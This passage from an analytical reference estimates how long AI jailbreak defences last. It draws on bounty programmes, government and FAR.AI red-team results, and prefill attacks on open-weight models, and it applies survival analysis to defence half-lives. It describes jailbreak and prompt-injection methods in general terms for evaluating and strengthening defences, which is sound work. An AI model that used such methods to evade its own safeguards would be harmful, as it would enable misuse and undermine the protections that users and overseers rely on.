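The combination beats either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

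Paid attackers tested all four systems. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if, on more than five of the target questions, it got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 0.073% |
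| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.050% |

The newer systems refuse less ordinary traffic than the previous generation, so their improvement does not come simply from refusing more. Some of the differences between rows could be due to chance. If the system with the probe had been no better than the previous generation, attackers would have found at most one high-risk attack about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence is firmer for the three redesigned systems combined, where attackers found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate.

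The time attackers needed did not rise steadily from one system to the next. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. The only high-risk attack on the system with the probe took 30 hours, though attackers spent 1,736 hours on that system in total. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the bounty rules before testing the two-stage system. For that system, Cunningham and colleagues rule out only jailbreaks that produce answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, whereas elsewhere they counted jailbreaks that produced half that detail.

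The two-stage classifier system had resisted manual attacks, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and considerable effort.

In the first of the two papers, nobody found a universal jailbreak in some 4,700 hours of attacks on a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic. In the second, attackers found four, at 27 hours each, in the system Anthropic calls the previous generation, which refused less than one request in a thousand. Attackers had probably learned something in between, but the comparison can't show how much, because the second system was much more permissive.

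All these tests probably understate the difficulty for a real attacker in one respect. Participants in the bounty programme could continue after the classifiers blocked them, and the first study counted people as active only after three blocks. A company that monitors its accounts might have banned them by then, though an attacker can open new ones.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Anthropic designed and ran those tests itself. AISI works with several of the leading companies, and its own specialists pose as attackers. Its report compares two leading models released six months apart. The specialists found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in both models, but it took them 10 minutes for the earlier one and over 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

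The two times cover somewhat different work. The specialist found and applied an already public weakness in the earlier model, but AISI had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Part of the 7 hours therefore reflects the lack of a public jailbreak to reuse. If someone published the new jailbreak and the company did nothing, the next attacker might again need only 10 minutes. AISI reports the weaknesses it finds so that the company can fix them.

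In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work at AISI, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and gives more examples of how much it varies. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A customer who knows only the longest time could badly overestimate how hard it is to get the same model to help with fraud, for example.

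AISI kept testing safeguards in 2026, including jointly with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. The two evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. An attacker might therefore not need a jailbreak to get such help.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

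In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the flagship models of four companies using the same method, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

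| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that random search costs about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither the newer Claude and GPT models nor their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yielded any universal jailbreaks.

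Timm and colleagues excluded every method that revises an attack according to the target's responses, citing cost, so all 1,500 jailbreaks in the test were static. They acknowledge that the excluded methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Failing such a test proves that a model is vulnerable, but passing it is much weaker evidence of robustness, as GPT-5 Mini's results in the twelve-defence study showed.

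The automatic grading also missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks in a sample that people had labelled, and counted 2.3 per cent of the failed ones as successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests could therefore score about 69 per cent and fall short of the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and the zeros do not rule out a jailbreak that works most of the time. But errors of this size can't explain the gap between 385 and zero.

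FAR.AI's earlier work may have helped the two models that held. Cunningham and colleagues thank the organisation for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI report on its own activities, describes similar work on GPT-5 that led OpenAI to make fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have already fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers knew how to exploit. This makes the comparison a little unfair to Google and SpaceXAI, but it also illustrates what maintenance achieves.

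### Repairing a model after a report

When a company runs a model on its own servers, one fix protects every customer at once. Users of ordinary software have to install each fix themselves, and often take months.

In June 2026, soon after Claude Fable 5's release, the US government told Anthropic that it knew of a way round the model's limits, and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Reed (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* that Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals and could do that only by shutting down both models. The company disagreed that the jailbreak justified such a step.

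Both models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the repair itself may have taken less time, because Anthropic also had to satisfy the government.

The 99 per cent figure applies to the technique that prompted the repair. The new classifier may work less well against variations, as repairs in Tensor Trust did. FAR.AI's tests, run after the repair in the week of 13 July, offer some reassurance, since none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But the tests did not start from the reported jailbreak and modify it, which an attacker whose method had stopped working would probably do.

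### DeepSeek, Kimi and copies that nobody can repair

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. The developers can't fix those copies, and anyone running one can switch off any classifier that is separate from the model. According to AISI, basic techniques can also remove refusal training cheaply.

For *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 100 per cent of requests without any changes, and took about 15 minutes to use. Two further attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on 99.6 per cent. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, unlike Claude Opus 4 under the attacks that Cunningham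 and colleagues measured.

The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were similar. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly. When they began its answer for it with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4 per cent. They published this on 9 November 2026, 17 days after the model's release. One of the successful attacks on DeepSeek in May had also worked by supplying the start of the answer.

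The gap between 0.3 and 99.4 per cent does not reflect protection from the model being new. The first figure is for direct requests, which are not attacks, so it does not measure protection against attackers. The second is for a kind of attack that existed before the model came out, and a developer could have tried it before release. The same is true for DeepSeek, whose new model did not gain even a brief period of protection from being unfamiliar.

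Open weights do not fully explain these failures. Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's own servers, where DeepSeek could have added classifiers or blocked a jailbreak that was already public. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have closed weights, and FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each. Publishing the weights matters more after a jailbreak is found, because a company that has kept them private can still repair its model.

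The developer of an open model can also leave dangerous knowledge out of it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. AISI mentions early evidence for this approach but considers it unclear how precisely developers can remove harmful knowledge and how well it works in practice.

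### Whether maintained safeguards decay

Each version of a safeguard becomes easier to beat the longer it stays unchanged, because attackers study it and publish what they find. The service it protects can still become harder to attack if the company replaces weak versions faster than attackers learn to beat the new ones. On the evidence from 2025 and 2026, the best-maintained services have been getting harder to jailbreak, at least for the kinds of misuse their owners worry about most.

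Investment seems to explain this better than the models' growing ability. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Comparisons within one model or company are more convincing. The model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took only 10 minutes on other subjects, although its ability was the same. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

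Factors other than money may also explain such differences. AISI points out that some dangerous subjects have few harmless uses, so a company can block them without annoying many customers. Timm and colleagues attribute the results for Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. That fits the dates, since Anthropic introduced its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI its layered safeguards that July. But a comparison of four companies can't separate the effect of that work from the effects of their other differences.

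None of these studies had equally skilled attackers return to an unchanged version a year later, so we don't know how quickly a version's safeguards decay. This is a larger gap in the case for steady improvement. Davies says that AISI's attackers have become more sophisticated every time defenders made progress, and expects this to continue. If so, the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours understates how much stronger the safeguards became, because the later attackers were more skilled and still needed longer. A model that takes 7 hours to break today may also take much less time next year if its owner stops working on it.

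Quick repairs help even when they make a model no harder to jailbreak, because they shorten the time each jailbreak works. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and finds a jailbreak in 7 hours. The jailbreak costs about $4 a day if it works for six months, but $700 a day if the company discovers and blocks it after one day. Blocking jailbreaks that quickly could ruin a business that sells access to jailbroken models. It would do little to stop someone who needs the model for a single afternoon, because a repair doesn't remove answers the attacker has already saved.

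Attackers can also choose a different model, as malware writers once chose Windows over the Mac. While Grok and Gemini are so much easier to jailbreak, a criminal who needs only what those models can do has little reason to spend weeks jailbreaking Claude or GPT. The best safeguards may therefore look stronger in everyday use than they are, because some attackers go elsewhere. This effect could disappear if the other companies' safeguards became as good.

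AISI argues that strong safeguards are worthwhile even if they only delay misuse, because governments and companies can use the delay to prepare. How long the delay lasts depends partly on other developers. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If open models match a closed model's dangerous capability that quickly, and their safeguards are as weak as DeepSeek's or Kimi's, determined attackers will have access to that capability in less than a year, even if nobody ever jailbreaks the closed model.

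## Estimating how long an advantage will last

Survival analysis is a set of methods that engineers use to predict how long machines will run and doctors use to predict how long patients will live. The same methods can also estimate how long a defence will delay attackers. The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that a defence is still unbroken after time *t*. The *hazard rate*, *h*, is the chance per unit of time that attackers break a defence that has held so far. The half-life is the time at which S(t) reaches one half.

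### Breaks divided by exposure

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate is the same at every age. In a short period Δ, a defence then survives with probability 1 − *h*Δ, and to last for a time *t* it has to survive *t* ÷ Δ such periods in a row. As the periods get shorter, the product of these probabilities approaches

S(t) = exp(−*ht*)

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives

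half-life = ln 2 ÷ *h* ≈ 0.693 ÷ *h*

The mean lifetime, 1 ÷ *h*, is longer than the half-life because a few defences last a very long time.

With a constant hazard, a defence that has held for two years has the same remaining half-life as a new one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the formula to the length of task that an AI agent can complete, points out that no other survival curve has this property. It also calculates that the chance of survival falls to 80 per cent after about a third of the half-life. An owner who wants a defence to have an 80 per cent chance of lasting until its next update should therefore schedule that update about a third of a half-life ahead.

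To estimate *h*, suppose an analyst follows ten defences. Attackers break six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 months. The other four still hold when the analyst stops watching them, after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. These four are *right-censored*, which means that the analyst knows only a lower limit on their lifetimes. The ten defences have a total exposure of 60 defence-months. Each break contributes a factor *h* to the probability of this record, and each month of exposure contributes a factor exp(−*h*), so the whole record has a probability proportional to *h*⁶ × exp(−60*h*). That expression is largest at *h* = 6 ÷ 60, and the general rule is

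*h* = number of breaks ÷ total exposure

The estimated break rate is 0.1 a month, which gives a half-life of 6.9 months. Leaving out the four unbroken defences would mean dividing 6 breaks by 30 months, which gives a half-life of 3.5 months, about half as long. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only six breaks, and the 95 per cent interval for the half-life runs from about 3 to 19 months.

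The *Kaplan–Meier method* does not require a constant hazard. At each break, the analyst multiplies the survival estimate by the share of the defences still under observation that survived. In the example, the estimate is 57 per cent after 5 months. At 7 months, attackers break one of the four defences still under observation, so the estimate drops to three quarters of 57 per cent, or 43 per cent. This puts the half-life at 7 months, almost the same as before.

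### When the hazard changes

The honeymoon data suggest that the hazard rises once somebody has found a first flaw. Suppose the waits for the first and second vulnerability each have a constant hazard, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The first wait is then longer with probability *h*₂ ÷ (*h*₁ + *h*₂). Clark and colleagues found that the first wait was longer in 431 of 700 releases, which makes *h*₂ about 1.6 times *h*₁ (431 ÷ 269). Under the same assumption, the median ratio of the first wait to the second should also be *h*₂ ÷ *h*₁, and the observed median was 1.54. The two figures are close, so the assumption seems to fit these data fairly well, although late and batched reports could produce the same pattern.

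When the hazard changes with age, comparing products of different ages can be misleading. Clark and colleagues note that Microsoft credited a new development process with reducing vulnerabilities in Windows Vista's first year to 66, compared with 119 in Windows XP. But XP had been out for six years by then, and had only 28 in its own first year. Comparing the two first years isn't entirely fair either, since more people were probably looking for flaws by the time Vista came out.

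The *Weibull* formula allows for a rising or falling hazard by adding one number, *k*. With a half-life of *m*, it can be written as

S(t) = ½ to the power of (*t* ÷ *m*)ᵏ

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises with age if *k* is above 1, and falls with age if *k* is below 1. A defence with a half-life of 7 months that has already lasted 7 months has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 7 if *k* is 1, 12.5 per cent if *k* is 2, and 75 per cent if *k* is 0.5. An analyst can estimate *k* from the same records as *h*, but needs many more than six breaks to do it well.

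The average hazard of a group of defences can fall without any of them getting stronger, because attackers tend to break the weaker ones first. Suppose half the defences have a hazard of 0.5 a month and the other half 0.05. The group's average hazard starts at 0.275. After a year, attackers have broken nearly all the weaker defences, and the average for those left is close to the 0.05 that the stronger half had from the start.

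### Hours of attack and days on the calendar

The calendar hazard combines two things that can change separately:

hazard per day = attacker effort per day × chance of a break per unit of effort

Suppose an expert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a defence in each hour of work, so that its half-life is 693 hours of attack. If attackers spend two hours a day on it between them, the half-life is 347 days, or almost a year. If a hundred people spend seven hours a day each, it is one day. (This assumes that a hundred people get as much done in a day as one person in a hundred days. In practice they would all begin by reading the same documentation.)

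Attackers can break some published defences within hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on an image-classifier defence that took two and a half hours from first inspecting the code to the final break, and reports that this was not unusual.

Effort can also be measured in attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that help with illegal tasks, counts how many attack strategies a tester tries before the first jailbreak. It plots the share of tests in which a jailbreak has occurred after each number of strategies, and summarises the curve by the area under it. If two models both fail half of the tests within the tester's limit, but one fails at the first strategy and the other at the last, the area is much larger for the model that fails early.

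### One break, or none

AISI's specialists needed about 7 hours to jailbreak the later of the two models they compared. If the chance of success stays the same for each further hour of work (a constant hazard), the 95 per cent interval for the mean time to a jailbreak is about 1.9 to 277 hours. With a mean of 1.9 hours, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of needing more than 7 hours, and with a mean of 277 hours, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding within 7.

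The comparison with the earlier model, which took 10 minutes to jailbreak, is just as uncertain. By the same method, the true ratio between the two mean times could be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 1,600. These intervals are probably too wide, because a jailbreak usually takes several steps, and the total time for several steps varies less, relative to its mean, than a single wait does. Even so, a company needs to time many attacks on its safeguard to learn how long the safeguard holds.

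When testers find no break at all, dividing breaks by exposure gives a hazard of zero, which is too good to be true. A better approach is to ask how high the hazard could be without making such a clean record unlikely. If testers spend 3,000 hours without success, the 95 per cent upper limit is the hazard at which they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing:

exp(−3,000*h*) = 0.05, so *h* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001 an hour

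If the hazard is constant and the testers resemble the attackers, the half-life is at least about 690 hours. The second condition is harder to meet, because real attackers may be more skilled, have better tools, or try something the testers did not think of.

Testers generally have to spend about 4.3 times the half-life they want to demonstrate without breaking the safeguard. Attackers who spend 100 hours a day on a safeguard reach 690 hours in only a week. Demonstrating a half-life of a year at that pace would take about 158,000 hours of testing, far more than in any of the bounty programmes described earlier.

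Timm and colleagues give a lower limit of this kind for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which they found no universal jailbreak. It is the least that an attacker would probably have to spend to find one, and they note that the true cost could be unlimited. Their counts also put an upper limit on the share of combinations that would work. None of 1,000 random combinations did, so the share is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That limit holds only for combinations from the same collection of building blocks, graded in the same way. The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues use them to compare how hard the models are to jailbreak, not to estimate what an attacker would pay.

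### RAND's study of secret exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used survival analysis to estimate how long exploits stay secret. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had obtained records of 207 exploits from a group of professional developers that the study calls BUSBY. All the exploits used flaws that had no public fix when BUSBY found them. An exploit's life began when BUSBY found the flaw and ended when somebody else found it and made it public.

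Of the 127 exploits with usable dates, 63 had ended this way by March 2016, and the other 64 were right-censored. The Kaplan–Meier median lifetime was 5.07 years (95 per cent interval 3.71 to 7.55). A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53 years.

Calculating the mean was harder because the survival curve had not reached zero when the data ended. Ablon and Bogart tried three formulas to extend it, including the Weibull, and chose a constant hazard. They estimated the hazard at 0.145 a year, which gives a mean of 6.9 years. Dividing breaks by exposure in their published life table gives the same hazard. The exposures below are approximate and count half a year for each exploit that ended or left observation during a year.

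| Year of life | Exploits at start | Made public | Exposure in years | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 127 | 26 | 111.5 | 0.23 |
| Second | 96 | 10 | 87.5 | 0.11 |
| Third | 79 | 8 | 70.5 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 62 | 5 | 56 | 0.09 |
| Fifth | 50 | 6 | 42 | 0.14 |
| Later years | 34 | 8 | 66 | 0.12 |
| All | 127 | 63 | 433.5 | 0.145 |

The hazard was about twice as high in the first year as afterwards, perhaps because some flaws were easy for anyone to find and outsiders found most of those early. Ablon and Bogart noticed that their curve was too high in the first two years but considered the hazard roughly constant. Their table casts some doubt on this. A constant hazard of 0.145 implies that 86 per cent of exploits last a year, whereas the table gives 79 per cent, with an interval of 71 to 85. Using a hazard of 0.23 for the first year and 0.115 after that gives a median of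 5.0 years, close to the Kaplan–Meier figure. It also raises the mean to nearly 8 years, which shows how much the mean depends on the formula.

The estimated chance that outsiders will find a given flaw within a year also depends on the method. The constant hazard gives 13.5 per cent, and the first year of the life table gives 21 per cent. Ablon and Bogart's most prominent figure, 5.7 per cent, is the median, over successive years, of the share of BUSBY's whole stockpile that outsiders made public. That stockpile includes many exploits that the survival analysis left out.

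Some of those omissions probably made the hazard look too high. The analysis excluded 13 exploits for products that nobody maintained any more, and 21 whose flaws had disappeared when developers rewrote the code. These had presumably gone undiscovered for some time, so leaving them out reduced the exposure without reducing the number of breaks. An estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits were also missing from the records because of current operations, and most of those were probably still secret.

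Another RAND study, of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, found much shorter lives. The two longest-lived categories of software had averages of 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years. Part of the difference may come from censoring, because a public catalogue lists only flaws that somebody has already found and omits the hidden ones that would raise the average most.

### Anderson's argument about open and closed systems

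The RAND data track individual flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson asked whether whole programs are safer if attackers can't read their code. His argument starts from a rule in reliability engineering that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Suppose testers trigger a particular flaw at a rate of *E* per hour, and developers fix it as soon as it appears. After *t* hours of testing, the flaw is still there with probability exp(−*Et*), so on average it adds *E* × exp(−*Et*) to the program's failure rate. A flaw with a high *E* has almost certainly gone by then, and one with a very low *E* hardly ever causes a failure. The flaws that add most are those with *E* = 1 ÷ *t*, and each of them adds about 0.37 ÷ *t*. In a program with many flaws of different kinds, the total over a wide range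 of *t* is approximately

failure rate = K ÷ *t*

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing therefore halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that hiding the code makes every flaw *d* times harder to find. If the developers tested the program with the code in front of them, attackers who lack it find flaws at a rate of only K ÷ *dt*. But if the testers lacked the code as well, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t* ÷ *d* hours with it. The program then has more flaws left in it, and the two effects cancel:

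(1 ÷ *d*) × K ÷ (*t* ÷ *d*) = K ÷ *t*

The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar defences. A new defence that makes attackers five times slower gives the owner a fivefold gain only if the owner's testers understood it better than the attackers do. If it confused the testers just as much, there is no gain. Once attackers have learned the defence, the failure rate rises back from K ÷ *dt* to K ÷ *t*, so in this model the novelty advantage is *d*. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later account of the argument, Anderson cites a suggestion that *d* is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

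The result holds only if a system has many independent flaws, people discover them at random, and developers fix them immediately. It also holds only after long testing, so it does not contradict the honeymoon data, which concern the first few flaws in a new version. Anderson expected real systems to depart from these conditions and was mainly interested in how they do so.

An estimate based on a defence's past record can be wrong if the number of attackers suddenly increases. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. Similarly, for many years few people outside the payment industry took an interest in the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed,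 and the technology became largely ineffective. An analyst who had seen, say, 15 years without a successful attack would have calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, a half-life of at least three and a half years, but this would have been correct only for the attackers of those 15 years.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what happens after someone releases a jailbreak, and it assumes that the release does not change how often people attempt misuse. The case of the bank processors gives reason to doubt that assumption, as do the researchers who told Ablon and Bogart that others swarm to a piece of code once somebody has found a bug in it.

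Anderson also explains why a defender may gain little from finding flaws. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 flaws, which lowers the attacker's chances by a tenth of one per cent. Anderson cites Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, which found that the supply of flaws in real software runs down very slowly, if at all.

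### What the records leave out

Records of broken defences are incomplete, and the gaps bias the estimate in different directions. A defence that nobody attacks adds months of exposure and no breaks, so it makes calendar lifetimes look longer. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Estimating a hazard rate from that count also requires knowing how many other defences specialists tried and failed to break, and how many they ignored.

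Failed attacks usually go unreported, so published results understate how much effort it takes to break a defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising vulnerability is easier to present as a contribution than a gradual improvement to a defence, which may later turn out not to withstand attack. Suppose ten people each spend 20 hours attacking the same defence, and only the one who succeeds publishes. The published record shows one break in 20 hours, which gives a half-life of 14 hours, but counting all ten attempts gives one break in 200 hours and a half-life of 139 hours.

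Successful attackers may also keep quiet, which makes defences look stronger than they are. Ablon and Bogart list several reasons why people do not report the flaws they find. Some save them for hacking contests with large prizes, some share them only within a private circle, and others wait until the maker stops supporting the product, since nobody will then repair the flaw. Several groups may therefore have known about an exploit that the study counted as secret.

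AI affects both parts of the calendar hazard: the work needed for a break and the effort attackers put in. If AI cuts the work to a tenth and attackers respond by putting in ten times as much effort, the hazard rises a hundredfold, and a half-life of two years falls to about a week. These factors are illustrative, but lifetimes measured before such a change can't be used without adjustment. An analyst could start with the old estimate of hours per break and adjust it by timing new attacks that use current AI tools.

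AI may also cause many defences to fail at about the same time. Ablon and Bogart note that even a deeply buried flaw can turn up repeatedly if different researchers use the same search techniques. The three teams that exploited the old PHP flaw in 2026 found it within weeks of one another, and attackers who all use a few similar AI models could find the same weaknesses within days. The formulas above treat breaks as independent. If ten defences share a weakness and fail in the same week, that is closer to one observation than to ten, and the calculated interval will be much too narrow.

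### Forecasts that someone later checked

None of the evaluations of language-model safeguards described so far forecasts how long a safeguard will last, so nobody can check how accurate such forecasts are. For ordinary software, there are a few such forecasts that people could compare with later data.

The worst of these was the expectation that people would find vulnerabilities fastest just after a release, which the honeymoon data contradicted. Clark and colleagues add that one well-known model did include a slow learning phase, but that Ozment showed its accuracy depended on the code staying the same, so its developers had never tested it on software that went through several versions.

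Anderson's claim that open and closed systems are equally secure held up better. In the RAND data, exploits lasted a mean of 6.5 years for open-source programs and 6.9 years for closed-source ones. The test is weak, though, because with 63 breaks in all, the hazard for open-source programs could have been anything from 0.66 to 1.82 times that for closed-source ones. It also measures how soon outsiders find a flaw that BUSBY had already found, which is not quite the failure rate in Anderson's formula.

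Anderson also compared Windows with Linux, with less success. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if users are testers, it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. But each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson suggested that Linux had better code to begin with and users who were more effective at testing it. That may be true, but without separate measurements of code quality and testing, the same explanation could account for almost any result.

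In 2015, RAND researchers put the chance that two parties find the same vulnerability within a year at roughly 10 per cent, which they intended only as a rough order of magnitude. BUSBY's records later gave 5.7 per cent for the whole stockpile and 13.5 per cent from the constant hazard, so the estimate was about right.

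## Reporting robustness that may come from novelty

To estimate how long a defence will last, an analyst needs test results that show what the attackers knew and how hard they tried. Many evaluations report only how the defence did against a list of known attacks. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues called such tests "of very limited utility", because a weak defence can pass them too. NIST has since described models as increasingly robust to known static attacks, which makes good scores against those attacks less useful for telling strong defences from weak ones.

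### What the guidance asks for

Much of Carlini and colleagues' advice is about checking that an attack failed because of the defence and not because of a mistake in the attack. A tester should double the number of steps an attack may take, and if it then succeeds more often, the first run stopped too early. An attack with no limit on how much it may change a picture should succeed every time, since it could swap the picture for another one. Testers should also try any newly invented attack on a defence that others have already broken. But Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list as a pass mark, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences, including Madry's adversarial training, fail some items.

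They also want testers to count a picture as vulnerable if any of the attacks worked on it. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 pictures, but on different ones, the defence fails on 80. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same effect for jailbreaks with adjustable settings. Counting a request as a success if any setting worked on it gave a rate 18 to 33 percentage points higher than that of the best single setting.

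Comparisons are fair only if both sides get the same number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that when an attack may collect five answers per request, the tester should also send the unchanged request five times. Otherwise the attack may get credit for an answer the model would have given anyway. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) says studies are hard to compare because their query budgets and assumptions about the attacker differ.

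CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the choice of attack and the number of attempts can affect the results. The agency tested an assistant running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The best existing prompt injection succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and British testers then developed new attacks against this model on some of the tasks and tried them on the others, where the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. In a further test with five malicious goals, making 25 attempts at each goal instead of one raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some goals must therefore have been much harder than others, which is a good reason to follow CAISI's advice and report results for each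 goal separately.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards on deployed models. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The list should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. Static tests are acceptable as one kind of evidence among several, and outsiders should either gather or assess the evidence.

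Real attackers may spend far more time on a safeguard than a company's testers can. To compensate, Google DeepMind's approach, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser thresholds. The paper also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not overlook the same things. Another useful habit, from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), is to write down what each possible result would mean before running the test.

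### A safety case with a deadline

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* presents one for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each tester has obtained against the hours spent. The developer adds the time a banned user would need to get a new account, rather than actually banning testers. It then models how many novices would give up if getting answers took that long.

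The testers continue testing after release, and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is going to exceed a set limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The safety case tests whether a month is soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices need time to turn answers into harm, so the developer has about two months to spare. Both periods are illustrative. The safety case is also unclear about when the month begins. One passage counts from when the developer identifies the risk, while a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. If a jailbreak circulated unnoticed for ten weeks, a developer who then took a month to respond would be too late. The argument also doesn't work for harm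 that takes only a few requests or a few days, a problem the safety case leaves open.

### Surviving protection

An evaluation can show how much of a defence's protection depends on novelty by reporting three attack success rates: *U* with no defence, *S* with the defence under a static attack, and *A* with the defence under an adapted attack. The share of the apparent protection that remains after adaptation is

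surviving protection = (*U* − *A*) ÷ (*U* − *S*)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks with no defence. With the defence, the static attack succeeds on 5 per cent and the adapted one on 50 per cent. The defence therefore lowers the success rate by 75 percentage points against the static attack but by only 30 against the adapted one. Its surviving protection is 30 ÷ 75 = 0.4, and the other 45 points are its novelty advantage. A surviving protection of 1 means that adaptation gained the attacker nothing, and a negative value means that no protection survived. This measure was devised for this reference and is not an established statistic.

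Here is the same calculation for three of the defences described earlier:

| Defence | *U* | *S* | *A* | Surviving protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSonar, for agents that load skills | 48.2% | 10.4% | 22.9% | 0.67 |
| Classifier that judges groups of queries | 77% | 0% | 97% | −0.26 |
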